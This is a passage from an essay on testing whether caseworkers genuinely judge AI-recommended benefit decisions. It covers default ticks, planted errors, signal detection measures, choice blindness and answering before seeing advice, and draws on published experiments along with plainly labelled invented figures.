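|---|---|---|
| Default | The tick is on "refuse" or on "grant" | The file and the written recommendation |
| Order | The position of each supplier on the list | The suppliers and their details |
| Confidence | The screen shows 70%, 95% or no figure | The file and the recommendation |
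| Source | The label names the software, a colleague or nobody | The recommendation and the reasons for it |
| Time allowed | Seven minutes or 20 | The file and the screen |

The meaning of a difference depends on the row. A caseworker who agrees more readily at 95% confidence than at 70% is treating the figure as evidence, and she doesn't know that it was chosen at random. The test measures how much the figure influences her. To learn how much a genuine figure should influence her, the office has to check the software's record. A source label raises the same problem if one source really is more reliable.

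Changing the time limit is different again, because a caseworker with 20 minutes may reach the doctor's letter on page nine. If refusals fall from 70% to 50% when caseworkers have longer, it is probably because they learn more about the case. The office still learns from this result that a fifth of these claimants lose their money because of its time limit.

### Changing the file as well as the screen

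Moving the tick tests only half of the criterion for capture, which also requires the decision to change with the merits. So the office should prepare a second version of the file that contains the decisive letter, while the software goes on recommending refusal. It then has four combinations to hand out at random. These are invented refusal rates:

| | Tick on "refuse" | Tick on "grant" |
|---|---|---|
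| File without the letter | 85% | 75% |
| File with the letter | 55% | 15% |

The letter lowers refusals by 60 percentage points when the tick is on "grant", but by only 30 when it is on "refuse". These caseworkers respond to the evidence, but half as much when the tick is against the claimant. Moving the tick from "grant" to "refuse" raises refusals by 40 points when the file includes the letter and by ten when it doesn't. An office that had tested only the file without the letter might have thought the effect tolerable. The test therefore needs files of varying difficulty, including some where the recommendation is wrong.

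### Who follows the default?

Suppose that in the simple test 80% of caseworkers refuse the claim when "refuse" (option A) is pre-ticked, and 35% refuse it when "grant" (option B) is pre-ticked. Suppose also that nobody picks an option *because* it isn't the default.

The 35% of caseworkers who refuse the claim when "grant" is ticked by default would also refuse it if "refuse" were ticked, since they refuse even against the default. By the same reasoning, the 20% who grant the claim when "refuse" is ticked would grant it either way. The other 45% are *default followers*, who choose whichever option is ticked.

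| Group | Tick on "refuse" | Tick on "grant" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses either way | Refuses | Refuses | 35% |
| Grants either way | Grants | Grants | 20% |
| Default follower | Refuses | Grants | 45% |

Among the 55% who choose consistently, 35/55 or about 64% choose refusal. In general, if a share *a*₁ chooses A when A is the default and a share *a*₀ chooses it when B is, then

share who choose consistently = *a*₀ + (1 − *a*₁)

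share of those who choose A = *a*₀ / (*a*₀ + 1 − *a*₁)

When "refuse" is ticked by default, 45 of every 80 refusals come from default followers, so more than half of the refused claimants would have been paid if the other option had been ticked. We can't say which ones, because each caseworker saw only one version of the screen. Showing her both would only partly help, since she may remember the file and want to look consistent.

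This analysis comes from *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018), which examines what people prefer when their choices depend on a feature like a default, which the paper calls a *frame*. Its result rests on four assumptions.

*Frame separability* means that the frame doesn't affect which option the person actually prefers. For an approver, it means that the position of the tick doesn't affect which decision she thinks is right. This fails if she takes the tick as advice from somebody who knows more, because her changed answer is then her real opinion, given the evidence she believes she has. The 45% would then include people who followed the tick for a reason.

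*Frame exogeneity* means that the people who see one frame don't differ systematically from those who see the other. Random assignment ensures this. An office that only compared its old files couldn't assume it, because the office may have preselected "refuse" for the weaker claims.

The *consistency principle* is that anyone who would choose the same option under both frames really prefers it. This is the assumption I would trust least in an approval office, if "really prefers" means "has judged the case". Suppose both screens show 92% beside the recommendation to refuse. A caseworker who anchors on the 92% will refuse wherever the tick is, and the calculation will count her as having a view of her own, although the test has shown only that she didn't follow the tick.

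*Frame monotonicity* is the assumption that nobody rejects the default just because it is the default. Some caseworkers may distrust the office's settings enough to do so. If 10% are such contrarians, they account for ten points of both the 35% and the 20%. That leaves 25% who refuse either way, 10% who grant either way and 55% who follow the default, so 25/35, or 71%, of consistent caseworkers choose refusal. Contrarians always move the calculated share towards one half, so 64% is a minimum for the true share.

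### What the followers would have chosen

Even if all four assumptions hold, the test doesn't show what the default followers themselves think of the claim. The share of all caseworkers who favour refusal could be anywhere from 35%, if every default follower privately favours granting the claim, to 80%, if every one favours refusing it. Without frame monotonicity, the range is 15% to 100%, which is too wide to be of much use.

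The 64% may not apply to followers, because their preferences may differ from everyone else's. There is evidence of this in the retirement plan that Madrian and Shea had studied. Goldin and Reck calculate from the enrolment rates under the two defaults that 63% of employees chose consistently and that 78% of those wanted to be members. Groups of employees with more consistent choosers also had more people who wanted to join, which suggests that the followers were less keen.

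After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimated that 71% of followers wanted to join. Using a model in which people stay with the default when they would gain little by leaving it, they estimated 56%. We can't tell from the data which estimate is closer to the truth.

The office can learn more by weakening the frame. Suppose that changing the ticked option had required filling in a long form, and the office then repeats the test with a single click instead. This time 70% refuse when the tick is on "refuse" and 40% when it is on "grant". So 40% refuse either way, 30% grant either way, and 30% still follow the tick. The 15% who stopped following it are made up of 5% of the total who now refuse and 10% who now grant. Only a third of them favour refusal, compared with 64% of those who chose consistently in the first test.

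Goldin and Reck also suggest varying time pressure for this purpose. This works for a choice between pension plans if the extra time doesn't change what the person wants. It works less well for a caseworker, because extra time lets her read more of the claim, which may change her view of it.

Goldin and Reck also allow for the position that people whose choice depends on the frame have no preference that ought to count, in which case the analysis covers only people who choose the same way in every frame. This seems harsh to me for shoppers, but it is plainly right for a caseworker who clicked without opening the file, since she formed no judgment that a better method could recover.

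### Comparing with a first judgement

Moving the tick doesn't show how the recommendation itself affects her. To test that, the office can ask her to record an answer, her *first judgement*, before she sees any recommendation. She then sees the recommendation and gives a final answer. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 worked this way.

When the answers are numbers, the office can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far the caseworker moves from her first answer towards the advice, divided by the gap between the two. Suppose she rates a claimant's difficulty in walking at 40 out of 100, the software suggests 80, and she settles on 70. She has moved 30 points across a gap of 40, so the weight is 0.75.

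*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight people gave to advice was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality. These averages can mislead, because a weight of 0.37 could mean that everybody moved about a third of the way toward the advice, or that 37% of people adopted it outright and the rest ignored it.

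Is 0.75 too much? It depends on how good the adviser is. If her errors and the software's are independent and neither leans in one direction, the weight that gives the most accurate final answer is

best weight = *s*² / (*s*² + *a*²)

where *s* is the typical size of her errors and *a* that of the software's. With equal errors, the best weight is 0.5. If her errors are about 1.7 times as large, it is 0.75, and moving from 40 to 70 is just what she should do. *Warranted deference* can therefore produce a very high weight. At the other extreme, *Context of advice* mentions an experiment by Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which the advice came from a random number generator, so any weight above zero was too much.

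The measure is also unreliable when the advice is close to the first judgement. If she starts at 78, the software suggests 80 and she ends at 85, the weight is 3.5, although the advice may not have caused the change. People sometimes change their minds simply because they look again, so the office needs a comparison group that gets a second look without any advice.

A more serious difficulty is that asking for a first judgement changes how much the recommendation influences the caseworker. Answering first makes her think about the file, and she may then be reluctant to change her answer. In the alien-medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people without timers followed poor advice slightly less often when they had to answer first. An office whose screens normally show the recommendation from the start will probably underestimate its influence if it tests this way. It can check by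 asking only a random half of its caseworkers for a first judgement and comparing the two groups' final decisions.

### Separating good advice from bad

A high weight of advice, or a high rate of switching to the software's answer, is a good sign if the advice was right and a bad one if it was wrong. The office therefore has to run the test on files whose correct outcome it knows, and count the files with right advice separately from those with wrong advice.

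In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues propose counting only the cases in which the approver's first judgement differs from the advice. When the two agree, the final answer can't show whether she relied on the software or on herself. *Relative AI reliance* is how often she switched when she was wrong at first and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often she kept her answer when she was right at first and the advice was wrong.

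Suppose she reviews 200 closed files. On 140 of them, she agrees with the software from the start and keeps her answer. Both are right on 130 of these and wrong on 10. She and the software disagree on the other 60.

| First judgement and advice | Files | She switches | She keeps her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is wrong, the software is right | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| She is right, the software is wrong | 20 | 12 | 8 |

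Her relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 40%. Neither figure means much alone, because a person who always switches scores 100% and 0%, and one who never switches scores 0% and 100%. She switches 75% of the time when the advice is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, so she can tell right advice from wrong, though not well.

If we had counted all 200 files, she would have seemed to follow correct advice 94% of the time (160 of 170), but she already had the right answer on 130 of those files.

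The example also shows that some ability to discriminate isn't necessarily enough to improve on the software. She gets 150 files right alone and 168 after seeing the advice, but the software alone gets 170.

When an office tests a new screen, it is important to look at responses to good and bad advice separately. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people whose explanations only listed the features the AI had used. They also had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no examples. The confidence intervals are wide (0.8% to 19.8% for the drop in self-reliance), but people who saw examples seem to have been more willing to follow advice, whether it was good or bad.

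An overall score for appropriate reliance on AI can rise even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. If most advice is right, anything that makes people more compliant will raise the score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied appropriately on the AI by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

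All these measures judge reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as one common definition of appropriate reliance but notes that the literature doesn't define the term well. This definition fits badly with *warranted deference*. A caseworker who follows the software every time, because it has a good record and nothing in the files reveals its errors, scores zero for self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues accept this and design their measure for errors that a person could in principle detect. Before the office blames anyone for a low score, it should find out whether careful reviewers with plenty of time can spot the errors.

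### How many decisions a test needs

Small tests miss all but the largest effects. For two equal groups, the number of decisions needed in each is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares choosing refusal in the two groups and *d* is the difference between them. The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For 45% against 55%, the formula gives about 390.

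| Difference to detect, near 50% | Decisions in each group |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 95 |
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |

About 15 decisions in each group would be enough to detect a 45-point gap like the one between 80% and 35%. Nearly every office would be unable to detect an effect as small as the two points that candidates gain from being listed first on some ballots. With 50 decisions in each group, the margin of error is about 20 points either way, so an office that finds no difference has learned very little.

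The formula assumes that the decisions are independent. If the office sets the tick separately for each file, one caseworker with 60 files a day could make the 780 decisions in 13 working days. If it gives each caseworker one setting for the whole test, it needs many more decisions, because some caseworkers are stricter than others. The required number grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of files per caseworker and *ρ* is the share of the variation in decisions due to differences between caseworkers. With 60 files each and a *ρ* of 0.05, the factor is 3.95, so each group needs about 1,540 decisions instead of 390, which takes 26 caseworkers per group.

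### When people get used to the software

Setting the tick file by file takes fewer resources, but it can understate how much the tick matters. A caseworker who keeps finding the tick on "grant" beside a recommendation to refuse will soon learn that it means nothing. In her ordinary work the tick always matches the recommendation, so she doesn't learn this.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) analyses the same problem in trials that give people an algorithm's advice for some decisions and withhold it for others. It defines four effects, which we can illustrate with invented figures for caseworkers after six months.

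| Caseworker's experience | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Has never had the software | 75% |
| Gets it today for the first time | 84% |
| Has had it all along | 80% |
| Had it until yesterday, works without it today | 71% |

The *global effect* compares constant use with no use, and is +5 points here. It is the sum of the *immediate effect* of getting the software for the first time (+9) and the *habituation effect* of having used it before (−4). The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the software with people who never had it. It is −4, which would mean using the software had made them worse at deciding alone. Reporting only the +5 would hide the initial benefit and its decline.

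If a trial randomly chooses which files show the software's advice, everyone gets only partly used to it. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with the software more often the more they use it, whether or not it is right. Suppose constant use eventually raises agreement by 20 points, but advice on half the files raises it by only ten. If the software is right 90% of the time, each extra point of agreement adds 0.8 points of accuracy, so the trial underestimates the software's benefit by eight points. It also misses half the growth in dependence, which an office worried about capture would want to measure.

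They propose randomising caseworkers instead of files. Some caseworkers always have the software, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it at staggered dates. This removes the bias but needs a lot of people. In their simulations of growing automation bias, the staggered design was more accurate overall only with more than about 175 decision-makers if the effect of past use was 20 points, and more than about 830 if it was ten. A benefits office with 30 caseworkers might do better to randomise files, provided it reports that the result is probably too low. Of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour at all.

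### Reviewers who guess the purpose

A tick that contradicts the recommendation may also make a caseworker suspect a test. She will then read more carefully than usual, so the office will conclude that its screens are safer than they are. A few people may instead give the answer they think the experimenter wants.

The office can't keep its tests secret indefinitely, and staff could fairly resent it for trying. It can announce that it runs tests throughout the year without saying when, or which feature it varies. Anthropic did something similar when it told its testers that it was evaluating them but not which behaviour it cared about. Afterwards the office should ask people what they thought the test was for. If those who guessed correctly were much less affected by the tick, the overall result probably underestimates the tick's effect, though those people may just be more attentive.

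### Real claims or closed ones?

If 45% of caseworkers follow the default on a borderline claim, choosing that default at random leaves 45 of every 100 such claims to chance. A claimant who loses her disability support this way clearly has reason to complain.

The office can use closed files to learn what the experiment would show, without risking anybody's income. It could argue that a random tick would still be an improvement, because its permanent tick on "refuse" already decides those claims, all of them against the claimant. That is a fair criticism of the permanent tick, but it doesn't justify the experiment.

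Randomising real cases is easier to defend when every version is true, the office could properly use any of them permanently, and it doesn't know which is best. Shuffling a list of suppliers meets these conditions, and is arguably fairer to the suppliers than a fixed order. Showing a genuine confidence figure to only some caseworkers also meets them, if somebody can correct mistakes before they do harm. Courts have allowed more than this. Wang and Baiocchi describe a field experiment by Imai and colleagues that randomised whether a judge had an algorithm's help in deciding whether to release a defendant before trial.

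Tests that use an invented confidence figure or a false source label need closed or simulated files, because in a live claim they would mislead the person who has to decide. Tests of any version that the office already believes to be worse also need such files. Closed files are more useful when an audit or an appeal has established the right outcome, which is needed to calculate relative AI reliance or self-reliance.

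The drawback is that nothing is at stake. A caseworker who knows that no claimant is waiting may click faster than she would at work, or take unusual care because her manager will see the results. She also can't phone the claimant's doctor. The office can get some idea of the difference by running one harmless test, such as showing or hiding a genuine confidence figure, on both live and closed files. If the effect is about the same in both, the office has more reason to trust the closed-file results for the tick.

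## Does the approver notice a wrong recommendation or a switched choice?

Moving the tick shows whether the screen influences the caseworker, but not how many of the software's mistakes she catches. The office can measure that with *planted errors*, which are recommendations it knows to be wrong and mixes in with the real ones. The dangerous command that Anthropic showed its testers was a planted error, though each tester saw only one.

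### Guns that exist only in the X-ray

Airport security officers who check X-ray images of baggage hardly ever see a real weapon. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, which inserts a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. An officer who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Missing it endangers nobody, because the weapon exists only on the screen.

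The system also records each officer's hit rate. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

Earlier studies found hit rates of roughly 80 to 90%, and the rate was 88% at the European airport where Riz à Porta and colleagues took their images. They asked 51 professional officers to rate 600 of these images, and the officers judged about a third unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects or lay at an odd angle, and others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Unrealistic images were much more common when the system projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%).

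Unrealistic images are generally easier to spot, so 88% is probably too high for real weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% among baggage screeners. That figure comes from different tests, but it suggests that a good score on projected images may not carry over to real threats. The scores are more useful for comparing officers, because those who do well on projected images also tend to do well in a certification test.

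It is harder to tell whether the practice makes flights safer. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research showing that airports that adopted the system detected more threats than those that didn't. They also note that performance data are classified, so outsiders can check very little.

### Planting errors in the benefits queue

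The benefits office should base its planted errors on mistakes its software has actually made. If appeals show that the software often overlooks paper letters and sometimes uses the wrong month's income, the planted files should contain both mistakes, and they should be about as hard to spot as they are in real files. An obvious error, such as an impossible age for the claimant, would test only whether the caseworker was looking at all.

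The office also has to make sure that no planted error takes effect. The safest way is to use closed claims with new names and dates, and to have the system discard the approver's decisions on them.

The test also needs enough planted errors to give a reliable estimate. If one file in 50 contains a planted error, a caseworker who handles 60 files a day sees about six a week. Estimating a hit rate of around 60% to within ten percentage points takes about 92 planted errors, or 15 weeks. A shorter test can easily mislead. If she catches all of the first ten, her true hit rate could still be as low as about 70%. Planting an error in every tenth file would cut the test to three weeks, but it would also make errors more common than usual, which can change how she reviews.

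To score the test, the office needs her false-alarm rate as well as her hit rate. It can't get the false-alarm rate by counting the real recommendations she rejects, since some of those may be wrong. It should also plant closed claims with recommendations it knows are right.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a dilemma in checking compliance with the AI Act. Checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while testing people in the many settings where they oversee AI takes considerable resources.

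### Two reviewers with the same hit rate

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The theory distinguishes between how well a person can tell wrong recommendations from right ones (*sensitivity*) and how readily they reject recommendations in general (*response bias*).

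Suppose each file leaves the caseworker with some degree of suspicion about the recommendation. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average, but some right ones look suspicious too. She rejects a recommendation when her suspicion passes a certain level, her *criterion*. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong recommendations, her sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

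*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A *d′* of 0 means that she can't tell right from wrong at all. The usual measure of the criterion is

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

A positive *c* means that she is reluctant to reject, and a negative one that she rejects readily.

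Two reviewers, Anna and Ben, each reject 60% of wrong recommendations.

| | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 5% | 0.25 + 1.64 = 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Ben | 60% | 55% | 0.25 − 0.13 = 0.1 | −0.2 |

An office that scored only the planted errors would rate Anna and Ben equally, even though Ben rejects far more correct recommendations. Suppose each reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 80 are wrong. Both reject 48 of the wrong ones. Anna also rejects 46 correct ones, so about half of her rejections are justified. Ben rejects 506 correct ones, so only 9% of his rejections are justified, compared with 8% if he rejected files at random.

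Even Anna barely reduces the number of mistakes if every rejection reverses the outcome. She misses 32 wrong recommendations and reverses 46 right ones, for a total of 78 mistakes, compared with 80 if nobody had reviewed the files. Her rejections are much more useful if they send the file to a second reviewer.

The two measures also point to different remedies. According to Gaube and colleagues, people need to have the relevant cues in time and be able to notice them, which a badly designed interface or a lack of training can prevent. If the software hides the doctor's letter, the caseworker's sensitivity falls. A four-minute override form is more likely to raise her criterion, because it makes her reluctant to reject the recommendation even when she has noticed a problem.

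Measuring only overall accuracy can miss a change in how much evidence people require before they decide. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared two designs in an online experiment with 290 people. One gave recommendations, and the other was built around weighing hypotheses. Both groups performed equally well, but those who got recommendations needed less evidence before they decided and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices. In a benefits office, such a change could replace some wrongful grants with wrongful refusals while accuracy stayed the same.

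### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets people missed. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more inclined to answer "nothing there" (their criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell whether a target was present (their sensitivity) hardly changed. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Professionals seemed to be affected about as much as novices.

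Some of this shift is sensible. If a share *q* of recommendations is wrong, a reviewer makes the fewest mistakes overall by rejecting those whose suspicion exceeds

*k* = *d′*/2 + ln[(1 − *q*)/*q*] / *d′*

where *k* is the number of standard deviations above the average for right recommendations. The rarer errors are, the more suspicious a file has to look before rejecting it is worthwhile. For a reviewer with Anna's *d′* of 1.9, the formula gives these results.

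| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Wrong ones she rejects | Right ones she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 0.1% |
| 8% | 37% | 1% |
| 20% | 59% | 5% |
| 50% | 83% | 17% |

If 8% of the recommendations were wrong, Anna would make 62 mistakes in 1,000 files instead of 78 if she rejected fewer recommendations, even though she would catch only 37% of the errors. These totals give equal weight to accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a correct one. If a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful grant, she should reject recommended refusals more readily than the table suggests.

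The table also shows how planting many errors can make a reviewer look better than she is in ordinary work. Suppose that 8% of real recommendations are wrong, but the office plants enough errors that half of the recommendations she sees in the test are wrong. If she adjusts to this, she will catch 83% of the errors in the test and 37% in her ordinary work, though her ability is the same in both. An office should therefore plant errors sparingly, and compare *d′* rather than hit rates if some caseworkers saw more planted errors than others.

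*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that people disengage from a task when there is rarely anything to find. This could look like a change of criterion, because an inattentive person approves everything and so has fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits. Planting a few glaring errors, such as a claimant aged 400, would help to tell the two apart, because an attentive caseworker with a strict criterion should still reject them, but an inattentive one may not.

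Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed to remove the effect, including a forced delay before people could answer and live feedback on which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Planting extra targets works better. In one of their experiments, 81 students searched for two rare letters, T and O, among similar shapes. Planting extra targets, mostly one of the two letters, raised detection of that letter in the ordinary trials from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In an earlier experiment, detection of a letter that the researchers never planted did not improve.

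Eye tracking suggests a reason. Students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often. If caseworkers do the same, planting files with overlooked correspondence could make them better at finding it but no better at noticing income from the wrong month. The office would then overestimate how well they catch errors in general. Searching for a T on a screen is very different from reading a disability claim, though, and Becker and colleagues think more varied targets might have a broader effect. Planting errors may not be the best remedy either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

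Feedback can help or harm. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in the criterion when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because most of this feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. In the experiment with 81 students, Becker and colleagues gave feedback to about half the students, and only after planted targets. Those students detected 75% of the targets in the ordinary trials, while the other students detected 68%. These results suggest telling the caseworker about each planted error she missed, but not confirming every correct approval.

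### Following an unfair recommendation

An approver may notice that something is wrong with a recommendation and follow it anyway. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes a test by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of how professionals respond to a discriminatory AI. In the test, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants had earlier taken part in an arithmetic task or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had picked did well or repaid more.

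About a third of the participants decided without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told everyone with an AI which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how gender and nationality had affected each applicant's grade.

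Professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. They followed neither closely, choosing the applicant with the clearly better grade only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people were too reluctant to use the AI rather than too trusting of it. Most of them would have earned more by following either AI, but those with an AI earned no more on average than those without.

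Even this limited influence changed who got picked. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led to discrimination against women and against Italians. Advice that people often ignore can still bias the results if its errors all favour the same group.

The researchers had pointed out the unfairness to the professionals, so the result doesn't show that they couldn't recognise it. They may have accepted it because they expected better results from the generic AI. Its predictions were more accurate (92% against 85% in the banking task), though the researchers hadn't tested either model on a separate set of people. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, people put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Sterz and colleagues would call this a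 lack of fitting intentions, which helping people detect unfairness wouldn't fix. The experiment could also have missed a small difference between the two AIs, because both used the same information about age, education, income and interview score, and so presumably agreed on many pairs.

### People who defend the option they turned down

The caseworker might also fail to notice that the decision on her screen isn't the one she made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues first tested this kind of failure, which they called *choice blindness*. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it, but in three of 15 rounds used a card trick to hand them the one they hadn't chosen.

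Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, or 30% counting those they reported after the experiment, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. When they didn't notice, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the face they had rejected had.

How often people notice a change varies a good deal between experiments. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, researchers altered three ratings given by each of 88 people, who noticed 40.5% of the changes. They noticed 35% of the first changes and 47% of the third, perhaps because catching one made them suspicious.

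People can miss a switch even in their moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper questionnaire about moral principles and current controversies, then secretly reversed two of their answers. Only 31% noticed both reversals. Many of the others argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments before.

The effect on political views is less consistent. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, switched people's responses to political statements in Argentina. Unlike in an earlier experiment in Sweden, the switches didn't change how people intended to vote. People were less confident about switched answers than about unswitched ones, even when they hadn't noticed the switch.

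*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) applied the method to people who judge AI answers. Developers often use such judgements to train language models, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fifty people read pairs of AI answers and chose the better one in each pair, and the researchers switched their choice in 200 trials. Some of those who didn't report a switch defended the answer they had rejected. Others gave only vague praise, or reasons that fitted their original choice, as if they still partly remembered it.

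That last reaction suggests that people can sense a switch without reporting it, but the developer would still record the wrong preference. Similarly, if the caseworker decides to grant a claim but signs an AI-drafted letter refusing it, the claimant loses the money even if she vaguely felt that something was wrong. The office could test for this using closed files, by reversing a few decisions on the confirmation page and counting how many caseworkers object.

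### What an explanation afterwards is worth

Choice blindness matters for audits because an auditor who doubts an approval will usually ask the approver to explain it. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* describes earlier comparisons in which the reasons people gave for switched and unswitched choices did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity, emotionality or complexity. So a listener may be unable to tell from a fluent explanation whether the speaker made the choice.

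Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a caseworker formed her own judgement on a file, and that caseworkers give a fluent explanation 95% of the time when they did and 80% of the time when they didn't. A fluent explanation then raises the probability only from 50% to 54% (0.95 / 1.75). Failing to give one is much stronger evidence and lowers the probability to 20% (0.05 / 0.25). These percentages are invented, but an explanation is always weak evidence if people can produce one almost as easily without having judged the case.

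One objection to the photograph experiment is that people had no reason to care, since nothing depended on which stranger they found more attractive. The two faces may also have seemed about equally appealing, and hardly anyone expects an experimenter to swap cards. People may have paid little attention to the photograph they got back or forgotten the other one. They may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet, and *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports evidence for this from people's behaviour and pupil size.

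The reply is a good reason not to apply the 13% to an approval office. A caseworker who has spent seven minutes on a claim and phoned the claimant's doctor would surely be more likely to notice that her decision had been reversed. But on her 500th file of the day, after 48 seconds on each, her situation is closer to that of the people with the photographs. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, judging by the title *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, and the moral questionnaire produced the effect on issues that people do care about.

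The experiments give reason to doubt that a good explanation reflects a real judgement. They don't show that people had no real preference, because the participants chose a face before anyone switched it, and that choice may have been entirely their own. If the caseworker says she refused a claim because there was no letter from a doctor, better evidence that the missing letter mattered would be that similar caseworkers decide differently when the file contains one.

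## How can a choice be presented so that the person still makes it?

If the caseworker misses many of the errors planted in the software's recommendations, her office will want to change how it presents cases to her. The best-known remedy is to ask for her first judgement before showing her the recommendation, in the hope that she will think harder about the file.

### Answering before seeing the advice

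Hospitals have tried checklists and pauses before a diagnosis to interrupt doctors' snap judgements. Researchers call these methods *cognitive forcing functions*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to advice from AI. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it, but it picked the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the meals.

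In some conditions, participants saw the suggestion at once. In the three forcing designs, they had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. The table combines the results of these three designs.

| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient, meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

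When the AI was wrong, people chose the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and 48% of the time with a forcing design. That is an improvement, but people without any AI still did much better on those meals. On a stricter measure, which also required the right replacement, overreliance fell only slightly, from 30% to 26%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

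Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the meals where the AI was wrong but by only one point overall, so it must have lowered accuracy on the other meals, from about 72% to 67% by my calculation. If people reacted the same way to a better or worse AI, forcing would raise overall accuracy only when more than about a fifth of the suggestions were wrong. With software that is wrong on 8% of files, it would lower accuracy by about three points. These figures are rough, since the one-point difference could easily be chance, but they suggest that forcing helps more when the advice is often bad.

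The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is the part that works. The people who did best when the AI was wrong also tended to like and trust the system less, so an office that asked its caseworkers which screen they preferred might well pick the less protective one. Forcing also seemed to help people who enjoy demanding thinking more than it helped others.

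### An AI that got steadily worse

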